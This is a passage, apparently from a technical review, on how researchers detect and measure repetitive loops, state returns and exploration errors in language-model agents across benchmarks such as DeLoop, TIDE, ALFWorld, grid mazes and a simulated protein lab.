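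Zenkri and Brock's explanation is that when a part won't move, an accurate report shows the agent the same situation as before and gives it no reason to try anything else, while a false report interrupts the repetition. This fits an agent whose goal is always to open the box and that responds to the same input in the same way. They describe the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism and note that both models are out of date.

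The loop count also needs a comparison with chance. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences of three actions, and a 20-step attempt contains 120 pairs of non-overlapping three-action sequences. An agent that picked parts at random would therefore average 120/64, or nearly two, matches per attempt, and most of its full-length attempts would count as loops. GPT-4o looped in about 80% of attempts with accurate reports, which may not be much more than chance. Attempts also end when the box opens, so success leaves less time to repeat anything. The higher success rate could therefore have caused some of the drop in looping, whereas the proposed explanation is that less looping raised the success rate.

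### Do repeats cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3-8B with summaries in use failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, the averages were 59.5% and 33.4%.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, found the same association by reading 120 trajectories from three coding agents. They labelled the relation between each action and the next, and counted a repetition when an agent took the same action again with the same parameters, such as re-running a test without changing the code.

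| Agent | Repetitions in successful runs | Repetitions in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% |

These are shares of consecutive pairs of actions, so longer runs do not automatically score higher. But the comparison included only about ten successful runs per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel say their analysis does not establish causes. Harder tasks, for instance, could produce both the repeats and the failures.

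Repeats are also common in runs that succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated only from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. By this fairly lenient rule, 44 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, contained repeated steps, and the agent completed 14 of those 44. Repeated steps were a much stronger warning of failure in MapReader, another of the paper's benchmarks, where 64 of 100 tasks contained them and the agent completed only 3 of those 64.

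Retrying after an error seems to be almost no help in predicting whether an agent will succeed. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional software tasks. After an error, agents retried the tool that had failed in about 47% of cases, whether or not the run went on to succeed. Lee suggests that retrying is a fixed response pattern. His main analysis tracks tool names but not arguments, so the 47% may include agents that corrected the call as well as agents that repeated it unchanged.

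*SWE-smith* (2025) measured repeated commands in runs of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. More than a quarter of the runs contained a string of at least ten repeated commands, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and strings of length ten were associated with an 89% chance of failure. Simple changes to the harness reduced the repetition but did not appear to increase the share of issues the model resolved, which suggests that the repeats were largely a symptom of being stuck rather than a cause of failure. The count also ignores arguments, and most of the longest strings consisted of commands to view parts of files, so an agent paging through a long file would score highly.

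*DeLoop* reports a similar result for a program that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier answer with a warning. Qwen3-8B proposed calls it had already run in 71.3% of tasks with the program and 69.8% without it, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. With the program, the loop rate was 46.7% including refused calls and 5.7% excluding them. A low loop rate may therefore reflect the harness more than the model.

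### Training the loops away

*DeLoop* mainly proposes changing the model itself. Whenever the agent loops, the training method uses the looping action as a bad example and the next action that differs from it and isn't a loop as a good one. In the server task, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server is the good one. The method needs no correct answers or scores, because both examples come from the agent's own log.

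The researchers used 8,000 of these pairs to train Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to choose the good example over the bad one in the same context. "Preference" here refers to these probabilities and does not imply that the training reveals or stabilises the agent's preferences among outcomes.

| Model, with summaries | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
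|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Almost all of the 8B model's loops disappeared, but its success rate hardly changed. Its average run fell from 15.00 steps to 4.67, partly because the model learned to stop. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the share of next actions that repeated the loop fell from 15.6% to 6.0%. The share that matched the recorded way out of the loop stayed at about 20%, while the share that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

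Stopping early did not make the answers worse. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0 steps. For the small model, then, the loops wasted a lot of computing time but rarely kept it from the right answer.

The larger models did benefit. Summaries had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 9.0 percentage points, and the training recovered 7.1 of them. A plausible reason is that each run has a fixed step limit, and a more capable model can make better use of the steps it saves. The training also raised the 32B model's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when it had its full history. So repetition probably causes some failures, at least in models that can solve the task once they stop repeating themselves.

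An agent can loop less after training without having a better memory. When the researchers deleted the record of a finished call at the 150 looping points, the trained 8B model repeated the call in 20.7% of samples, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model. Memory cannot explain this difference, because the record was missing for both models. Training had made the model less likely to make the call in general, even when it had never made it before (61.4% of samples, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model).

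### Polling, re-testing and empty repeats

Many repeats are good practice. An agent waiting for a program to finish may have to poll it, which means checking its status repeatedly until it changes. PraisonAI's *Doom Loop Detection*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, advises developers to raise the thresholds or switch off the relevant check when an agent has a good reason to poll. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a similar product that lets developers exempt tools they know repeat harmlessly.

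Research counts do not always allow for legitimate reasons to repeat an action. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts any agent that makes an identical call for three or more turns in a row. It found this in 12.4% of one model's samples and concluded that the agent was unable to process feedback. An agent that repeats a call while waiting for a slow program would also meet this definition.

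*DeLoop* partly separates the two kinds by treating a repeated call as informative if it returns a new observation. Training reduced looping actions, the uninformative repeats, from 24.9% to 2.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps, and informative repeats from 10.6% to 5.8%.

Checking for a new observation is an imperfect way to tell whether a repeated action was worthwhile. Suppose an agent runs the tests, edits the code and runs them again, and both times the output is "1 test fails". DeLoop's rule counts the second run as a looping action, even though the agent learned from it that the edit had not worked. The rule can also miss a useless repeat. Many test programs print how long they took, so running the same tests twice on unchanged code may give "passed in 0.41 seconds" and then "passed in 0.43 seconds". The rule treats the second result as new, although the agent has learned nothing useful about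 the code.

As with reversals, whether a repeated call is useful depends on whether the agent had anything relevant to learn. If nothing relevant has changed since the first call and its result is still in the context, the agent gains nothing by repeating it. Repeating the call makes sense, whatever the result, if the agent has edited the code or the program it is waiting for has had time to finish. The log alone is often not enough to distinguish these cases, because it does not list what each call depends on.

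Even useful repeats can be associated with failure. With the full history available, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in Qwen3-8B's tasks with exact loops as in those without. For repeats that returned something new, the odds ratio was 2.00. Nearly identical calls were more common in the tasks the model solved.

Counts of repeated actions can also miss thrashing. *CURA* (2026) examined agents that operate ordinary desktop software. In three failed runs, the agent kept reopening the same spreadsheet tool about every 15 steps while switching between menus, macros and scripts. A rule based on recurring three-action sequences agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged agents doing repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. *CURA* concludes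 that a usable detector needs some measure of progress, such as whether the files have changed.

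## How is a return to an earlier environment state detected?

Counting repeated actions doesn't show whether the environment has changed. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complains that the loop detector made the tool unusable for an agent playing a computer game. The agent's repeated screenshots between moves set off the detector. Comparing environment states can avoid this mistake because the position in the game changes between screenshots.

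### Choosing what to compare

To detect a return, a researcher chooses which features of the environment count as the state, encodes them as text or a hash, and stores the encoding after every action. A program flags a match whenever a new encoding equals a stored one. The later steps are routine, but the choice of features can determine whether a return is detected.

In the basket run, if the state is the text of `pricing.py`, there are three matches, including the test run that changed nothing. If the state covers every file in the folder and the harness keeps a command log there, the log grows at each step, so no state recurs and the count is zero. A timestamp in the state would have the same effect. If the state is only the list of file names, it never changes, and all four steps are matches.

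A coarse but reasonable-looking summary of the environment state can show a return that never happened. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a puzzle called Turn On Lights, in which a light may respond only when certain other lights are on or off. The agent has to discover these conditions and turn on every light. Suppose light 1 is on, light 2 is off, and light 2 responds only while light 1 is off. The agent must turn light 1 off, turn light 2 on, and turn light 1 back on. The number of lit lights goes 1, 0, 1, 2, so a program that records only this number reports a return after the second move. Xu and colleagues instead use the on/off state of each light, which never repeats in this solution.

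*Stop Going in Circles* leaves the step number and action history out of its states, because both change even when an agent is stuck. For the household tasks in ALFWorld, it keeps a sorted list of allowed actions, so that their order makes no difference, and a table of confirmed facts, such as what the agent has found inside containers. Because this table partly records what the agent knows, opening a drawer for the first time, finding nothing and closing it produces a new encoding even though the room is unchanged. This is a sensible way to treat exploration, but it gives "return" a different meaning from the one in Turn On Lights.

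Exact matching works badly on screenshots because a clock in the corner is enough to make two screens differ. For agents that operate graphical software, *TIDE* uses an image model to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity reaches 0.999. Screens that differ only in the clock may then count as the same state, but so may screens that differ by one digit in a spreadsheet.

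*VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes an agent that must change its strategy when roughly the same screen recurs three times. The paper's formula compares only the three most recent screens, so all three must look alike. An agent that alternates between two screens would not trigger this rule, although a separate model also reviews the recent trajectory and might detect the pattern.

### Cycles, loops and the loop ratio

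*TIDE* treats a trajectory as a path through states, with an action between each state and the next. A *cycle* is a stretch from state *s*ᵢ to a later state *s*ⱼ, where *s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ and the stretch contains no smaller cycle. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length one. A *loop* is a cycle that repeats the cycle immediately before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of actions that belong to loops:

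LR = Σ (*j* − *i*) / total number of actions,

where the sum runs over the loops.

| Path | Cycles | Loops | Loop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A-B-A | A-B-A, B-A-B, A-B-A | The second A-B-A | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A-B-A-C-A | A-B-A, A-C-A | None | 0 |
| A-B-C-A | A-B-C-A | None | 0 |

The definition deliberately excludes cases where an agent goes back to A and then tries something new, as in the second path. It also excludes an undo that happens only once. The basket run scores 0 because the test run is one cycle, and removing and restoring the line is a different one.

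Cyclic preferences also go undetected at first. The agent in the earlier example, which pays 1 unit for each swap from A to B to C and back to A, scores 0 after its first cycle. It scores 0.5 after its second, when it has already lost 6 of its 10 units.

The loop ratio also misses returns with other steps in between. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, asked models to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, with other attempts in between. QwQ-32B alternated between two attempts 90 times, until it had used up its token budget. These are steps in written reasoning rather than tool calls, but the loop ratio would score the first pattern at or near zero and the second very high. Lu and colleagues suggest that models revisit states because they keep no explicit list of the ones they have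 tried and mostly detect repetition in recent text. If so, the returns that the loop ratio misses happen largely because models lose track of earlier states.

The formula overcounts longer alternations because the loops overlap. Ten moves back and forth between A and B contain seven loops of two actions, which gives a ratio of 14/10, or 140%. The pseudocode in *TIDE* undercounts them. It compares each cycle with the last one it found, and in A-B-A-B-A the overlapping cycle B-A-B comes between the two A-B-A cycles, so the path scores 0 instead of 0.5. The same thing happens with any repeated cycle of two or more actions. If the program behind the published figures works like the pseudocode, those figures count only repeated actions that changed nothing, such as walking into a wall, and no reversals.

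### Loop ratios in five environments

*TIDE* tested 17 models in five text environments. In BlocksWorld the agent stacks blocks into a given arrangement, in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in WebShop it buys a product from a simulated online shop. The other two are Sudoku and ALFWorld. These are some of the loop ratios, in percent:

| Model | FrozenLake | WebShop | BlocksWorld | Sudoku | ALFWorld |
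|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 36.7 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 14.7 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The strongest models, all from 2025, hardly looped, so this measure would probably detect little looping in newer models on such tasks. Strong models also finish sooner, which gives them less time to loop.

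*TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family consistently loop less. This is mostly true, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 model looped more than the smaller one. A low loop ratio is also not a sign of skill. In FrozenLake, Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5.4% and solved 12% of the tasks, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a ratio of 37.7% and solved 61%.

Loops were also common in graphical software. GPT-4o, paired with a smaller model that located items on the screen, had a loop ratio of 36.8% in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. For four of the five systems that *TIDE* examined there, clicks made up about half of the actions in loops. *TIDE* suggests that the agents had trouble hitting the right part of the screen, in which case the repeated clicks would reflect poor aim rather than unstable goals. Clicking is common in any desktop task, though, so the share of clicks is fairly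 weak evidence for this explanation.

### Confidence inside loops

If an agent loops because it wavers between options, its probabilities should be spread over several actions. Entropy measures this spread. For actions with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

An agent that chooses the edited file with probability 0.7 and the original with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

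*TIDE* compared the average entropy of actions inside and outside loops and found that it was remarkably low inside them. If an action had been sampled again at the same point in a loop, it would probably have been the same. This suggests rigidity rather than wavering, and best fits loops in which an agent repeats an action that has no effect.

Low entropy is evidence that random choice didn't cause a loop, but it doesn't rule out cyclic preferences. An agent that always prefers the version of the file it doesn't have would also have low entropy at every step. A researcher needs to know whether the state changed within each loop to distinguish this agent from one stuck on a single useless action, and the averages don't show this because they combine the two cases.

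The low entropy may also partly result from looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that a model's probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins and become more concentrated with each repeat. The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy task by including loops in one of every thousand training examples. This barely changed the model's early choices, but once the model had looped, it became much more likely to continue.

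Another possible cause is the length of the run. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that at low temperatures, entropy falls as a model's own text accumulates, but it stays roughly flat at a temperature of 1. *TIDE* used a temperature of 0.7, and a loop can only begin once the run contains something to repeat. A fairer comparison would match actions inside and outside loops by their position in the run.

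In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues compared the entropy of command-line agents' recent actions with a baseline from behaviour without loops. The two diverged tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began, so repetition cannot explain all of the drop in entropy. The length of the run could still contribute if the baseline came from earlier turns.

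Adjusting the temperature to make actions more varied lowered the loop rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 13.7% to 8.2%, and summarising the history lowered it to 9.6%. For Klear-8B-SFT, the same changes lowered the rate from 26.7% to 22.9% and 24.5%, respectively. The drop with more varied actions suggests that random draws were not causing the loops.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reports similar evidence from agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. Lower temperatures produced more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. Retries included both repeating one action and alternating between two, so the count does not show whether alternation alone became more common.

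*DeLoop* found the opposite on both points, with Qwen3-8B looping somewhat more at a higher temperature and much more with summaries. The studies count different things, and summaries could either reduce or increase looping. They remove the repetitive text that makes a model more confident, but they can also remove the record of what the agent has done.

### Counting state–action pairs

An agent that returns to a state and does something different may be making progress, so some researchers count repeated pairs of a state and an action. Xu and colleagues count a pair as part of a loop if the agent repeats it immediately and neither attempt makes progress. Their loop ratio is the share of actions in such repeats. They apply it to Turn On Lights and to a task in which the agent installs software packages with hidden compatibility rules. In the package task, the state is the version of each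 package.

Read literally, this rule detects an agent that keeps pressing an unresponsive switch, but not one that repeatedly turns the same light on and off, because the state changes with each press.

Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks. But when Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, they found repeated invalid actions in only 13. They found poor exploration in 38 and poor use of memory in 27, and some runs had more than one problem. When the researchers told the models the hidden rules of the lights, Gemini's success rate rose from 44% to 100% and GPT-5's from 28% to 100%. The goal was the same in both versions, so these agents lacked knowledge of the rules rather than a stable goal.

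The rule in *Stop Going in Circles* counts repeats even when they are not consecutive, so it would flag the agent switching the light on and off at the fifth press, when the light is turned on for the third time. The paper's agent runs on Jev, a fast model that scores the allowed actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. On its own, it continued until the 100-step limit. In another run of the same task, the software handed control to a language model for two actions when Jev was about to repeat itself a third time. The language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Jev had apparently not worked out that the tomato had to come out again.

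The paper's counts for Jev working alone allow a comparison of runs with and without repeats:

| Benchmark | Repeats, failed | Repeats, succeeded | No repeats, failed | No repeats, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 30 | 14 | 0 | 90 |
| MapReader | 61 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| TextWorld cooking | 44 | 7 | 2 | 47 |

Nearly every failure involved repeats, but this is not very surprising, because an unsuccessful run usually continues for 100 steps and a small world offers only so many new things to do in that time. In the cooking game, an agent can fail without repeats because it can lose early by ruining an ingredient. The benchmarks are also not quite comparable, because in ALFWorld the counters restart when the agent confirms something new, while in the other two they continue through the whole run.

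The researchers also tested whether the repetition itself caused failures. Instead of letting Jev repeat an action a third time, they made it take its highest-scoring alternative. Its success rate rose from 39% to 62% in MapReader, from 54% to 66% in cooking and from 78% to 89% in ALFWorld. Jev's scoring was unchanged, so at least some of the failures came from the repetition.

However, removing repeats was not enough to solve most of the remaining tasks. In MapReader, the substitution cut repeated steps from 5,462 to 42. With occasional help from the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent repeated 282 steps, but its success rate was much higher, at 97%, because the language model could plan a way forward.

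### When the state cannot be read

Many agents work with services whose internal state researchers cannot inspect. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) looks for unproductive cycles using only the record of which operations ran and what they returned. George, Ray and colleagues built an application that answers questions about the stock market, with one agent supervising two others, and collected 1,575 trajectories. They labelled 57 as containing an unproductive cycle, meaning that the agent either hit a limit on repeated calls or kept fetching information it already had.

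One of their methods lists the operations in order and looks for sequences of three or more that recur unusually often. Another converts the outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and flags related operations whose outputs are very similar. The combined method checks the order of calls first, then uses similarity to confirm any suspected cycle. The researchers also tried counting how often each operation called another, regardless of order.

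In the results below, precision is the share of flagged trajectories that had a bad cycle, recall is the share of bad cycles that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls between operations | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Order of calls | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Order of calls, then similarity | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

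The combined method found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. Its accuracy was 98%, but bad cycles are so rare in this dataset that a program that flagged nothing would be right 96% of the time. These figures come from the thresholds that worked best on the same trajectories, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Many of the similarity method's false alarms came from share prices. A program that compares meaning can rate the daily prices of two companies as almost identical even when the numbers are quite different. An agent that looked up both companies, as the user had asked, therefore appeared to be fetching the same information twice.

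## How much retracing does sensible exploration need?

An agent with a complete map never has to pass through the same place twice, as long as every step carries a penalty and only the destination matters. Without a map, it has to turn back fairly often, because it can only discover that a corridor is a dead end by walking down it. A fair count of wasted returns must therefore exclude those that exploration requires.

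### Exploring without a map

Suppose an agent is looking for a key in a building with a hall and four rooms. The hall has doors to A and B, and A also has doors to C and D. The agent can see the doors of the room it is in, but not what lies behind them. It uses depth-first search, which means that it takes a door it hasn't used whenever there is one, and otherwise leaves by the door it first came in through. Its route might be:

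hall → A → C → A → D → A → hall → B

The key is in B, so an agent with a map would have needed one move. This agent made seven, and three of them led back to a room it had already visited. None of the three was a mistake, because C and D are dead ends and the only way from A to B is through the hall.

In graph theory, places are called nodes and the connections between them are called edges. This building has four edges, and depth-first search crosses each one at most twice, once in each direction. Exploring everything and returning to the hall would therefore take eight moves. The agent took seven because it stopped in B. Visiting B first and finishing in D would have taken only six, but the agent had no way of knowing that, so the extra move was bad luck.

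The same limit holds for any graph whose edges the agent can cross in both directions. With |*E*| edges, depth-first search takes at most 2|*E*| moves. An agent that has to visit every node may have to retrace some steps even if it has a map. Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel (2024), in *Graph Exploration*, give the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a line of nodes. It must walk to one end, come back and walk to the other. With seven nodes, that takes nine moves for six edges.

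Crossing each edge at most twice doesn't always give the shortest exploration, though. In *Exploring Unknown Undirected Graphs*, Panaite and Pelc (1999) describe a method that needs at most |*E*| + 3|*V*| moves, where |*V*| is the number of nodes. A building with 20 rooms, each connected to all the others, has 190 edges, so the limit is 380 moves for depth-first search and 250 for their method. The agent saves moves by going back mostly along a small set of familiar edges, some of which it crosses three times or more. An agent that walks down the same corridor for the third time may therefore be following the better plan.

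### Scoring moves in a maze

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure of wasted moves on the twice-per-edge limit. The agents move up, down, left or right on a grid with obstacles. At each cell, they learn which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task.

A hidden task graph determines which tasks the agent must complete before others. To complete a task, the agent has to be on that task's cell after meeting the prerequisites, so if it finds a task too early, it has to come back later. When it finds a task, it learns the names of the related tasks but not where they are. The names are random codes such as D7UX, so the agent can't guess the order from everyday knowledge. The run ends when the agent completes the goal task or runs out of moves. The limit, which the agent doesn't know, is three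 moves per open cell on the map.

Park and colleagues use four cases to decide where a sensible agent could be heading. A task is "pending" if the agent has found it and met its prerequisites but hasn't completed it. "Exploitation" means acting on what the agent already knows, and "new cells" are open cells next to ones it has visited.

| Case | Situation | Sensible destinations | Required action |
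|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No task is pending | Any new cell | Exploration |
| 2 | The goal task is pending | The goal | Exploitation |
| 3 | Only other tasks are pending, and no new cells remain | Any pending task | Exploitation |
| 4 | Only other tasks are pending, and new cells remain | Any pending task or new cell | Either |

Entering a new cell or completing a pending task is a progress event and never counts as an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. When there is only one destination, this test alone decides whether such a move is an error. If the pending goal is three cells east along a straight corridor, a step west is an error the first time the agent takes it.

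This test is too weak when there are several destinations. In a corridor with a new cell at each end, every step east gets closer to one of them and every step west gets closer to the other, so the agent could pace up and down forever without an error. For moves that do get closer to one of several destinations, Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score, which looks at the path since the last progress event:

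*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

- *c* is the number of different edges in that path, minus the number of different cells, plus 1. It goes up by one whenever the agent closes a new ring.
- *e* is the number of edge crossings beyond two, added up over all edges.
- *n* is the number of visits beyond two, added up over all cells.

A move is an error if it raises *S*. Suppose the agent walks back and forth between neighbouring cells *u* and *v*, with no progress events on the way:

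| Move | Cell | Crossings so far | Visits to *u* | Visits to *v* | *c* | *e* | *n* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *u* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *v* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | *u* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | *v* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | *u* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The agent can go out and come back once without error, and every move after that counts as an error. The stale score detects a ring one lap sooner than *TIDE*'s loop ratio does. If an agent walks around four cells it already knows, *c* rises to 1 as it completes the first lap. Oddly, the second lap adds only one more error, on its last move.

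### Free reversals and missed thrashing

The depth-first search for the key produces no errors under these rules, even though the agent enters room A three times. The counts restart whenever it reaches a new room, and it never doubles back between one new room and the next.

An agent that remembers the maze never needs to double back between progress events. During these stretches it crosses only cells it has already seen, which look the same the second time, so it could take the shortest route to its next destination. If it sets off towards one end of a corridor and turns around halfway, no new observation explains the change. It may have noticed a mistake in its planning, or it may have switched goals for no reason. The stale score allows one such reversal without penalty, so a researcher looking for unstable preferences should also examine moves that the score doesn't flag.

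Restarting the counts creates a bigger gap. Suppose an agent is in a straight corridor of 20 cells. It has visited the middle ten and is standing at the eastern end of them, with five new cells to explore on each side. If it finishes the east side and then walks west, it needs 24 moves. If it instead alternates between the two sides, entering one new cell in the east, then one in the west, it needs 136 moves, far more than the limit of 60 for a map of this size. Yet none of these moves counts as an error, because each one brings the agent closer to a new cell, and reaching that cell resets the counts. The agent is clearly thrashing, since it keeps switching between two plans and makes very little progress for its effort.

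### Thirteen models in the maze

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all at a temperature of zero. They calculated exploration and exploitation error rates by dividing the errors by the number of moves in the relevant cases. Errors in case 4 counted towards both rates.

Models with low exploration error succeeded much more often. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for almost all the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). Park and colleagues point out that an agent has to find the tasks before it can complete them. An agent that finds little has few chances to misuse what it knows, so it can fail despite a low exploitation error rate.

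The 0.947 comes from comparing models, and it doesn't show that the errors caused the failures. More capable models probably explore better and also do other things better. Failed runs also include more late wandering, which probably raises the error rate. Park and colleagues warn that the rates depend on the path each agent happens to take, so they don't work as an overall ranking.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every maze. In the second half of a run, Gemini kept exploring new cells on its way to known tasks. Claude tended to stay on cells it had already visited, even when a route through new cells was just as short. A measure that compared every path with one ideal path would have penalised at least one of the two models.

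The most informative experiment gave two of the models an explicit record of the maze. At every move, a simple program listed the cells the agent had visited, the new cells it could reach, the obstacles, the tasks it had found and the tasks that were ready to complete. All of this could be worked out from observations the agent had already received.

| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
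|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| The same, with the record | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| The same, with the record | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

Exploration errors fell by more than four fifths in both models. The goal was the same and the record contained no new facts, so most of these errors probably came from difficulty keeping track of the maze or planning a route through it. The record would have helped less if the agents had kept changing their minds about where to go.

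Instructions made a difference too. According to the study's project page, one sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. (The page puts GPT-4.1's original exploration error at 0.123, against 0.297 in the paper, so the exact levels are uncertain.)

Scores in an abstract maze may not carry over to ordinary tasks. When Park and colleagues replaced the codes with names from a pasta recipe in a small set of mazes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of runs either way, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241. The change reversed the two models' ranking on exploration error.

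### Too little going back

An agent can also turn back too rarely, and a count of returns would make this look like a strength. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a tree in which every node has a hidden reward and let them look up a fixed number of nodes. Some branches start with fairly high rewards but barely improve, while others start low and end with the best rewards in the tree. The model can look up any node next to one it has already seen, so going back to an earlier branch uses no extra lookups.

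Models often chose a branch and followed it to the end, even when it turned out to be poor. With 48 lookups, GPT-5 on average found a node worth 63% of the maximum. A few lines of code that picked nodes at random, favouring those whose parents had high rewards, reached 96%.

Splitting the lookups between several independent runs and keeping the best result helped the models, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that it can't help an agent that already searches optimally in these tasks. Splitting probably helps because each new run starts without being committed to a particular branch. Replacing the history with a summary from time to time also helped.

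### Repeating a noisy measurement

A second look at a cell in the maze reveals nothing new, but repeating a noisy measurement can be valuable. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) introduces Wellocate, a simulated laboratory that tests how agents divide a limited number of measurements between new candidates and repeats. Each candidate is a four-letter string that stands for a protein variant. The agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and then nominates one candidate. Its score is that candidate's true value, which the agent never sees.

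Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of about 7.3% of the true value. Suppose one candidate has a true value of 8.0 and another 7.7. If the agent measures each once, the worse one will score higher about 36% of the time. With four readings each, this falls to about 23%, but that takes six extra measurements, a tenth of the total, which the agent could have used on new candidates.

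Karim and Keon tested five models on a generated set of candidates, which they call the grid, and on data from two real proteins. They disguised the protein data so that the models couldn't answer from memory. For comparison, they wrote simple search programs. One, the guessing rule, tries small changes to its best candidate so far and repeats that candidate a fixed number of times per round. These are the results for the grid and one of the proteins, GB1. The best candidate is worth 8.76 in both.

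| Agent | Re-tests, grid | Final pick, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

On the grid, the models repeated measurements either too often or too rarely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 spent most of their measurements on repeats. They chose well among the candidates they had tested, but had tested too few to find the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, then often chose a candidate that had measured well by luck. In 78% of its grid runs, it had measured its final choice only once.

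The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the best candidates are to each other, so no single limit on repeats would suit both the grid and GB1. On the grid, the top ten candidates span only about a third of the noise's standard deviation, so single readings easily put them in the wrong order. On GB1, they span almost three standard deviations, and the guessing rule does best with no planned repeats. Re-testing starts to help there only when the noise is about eight times as large.

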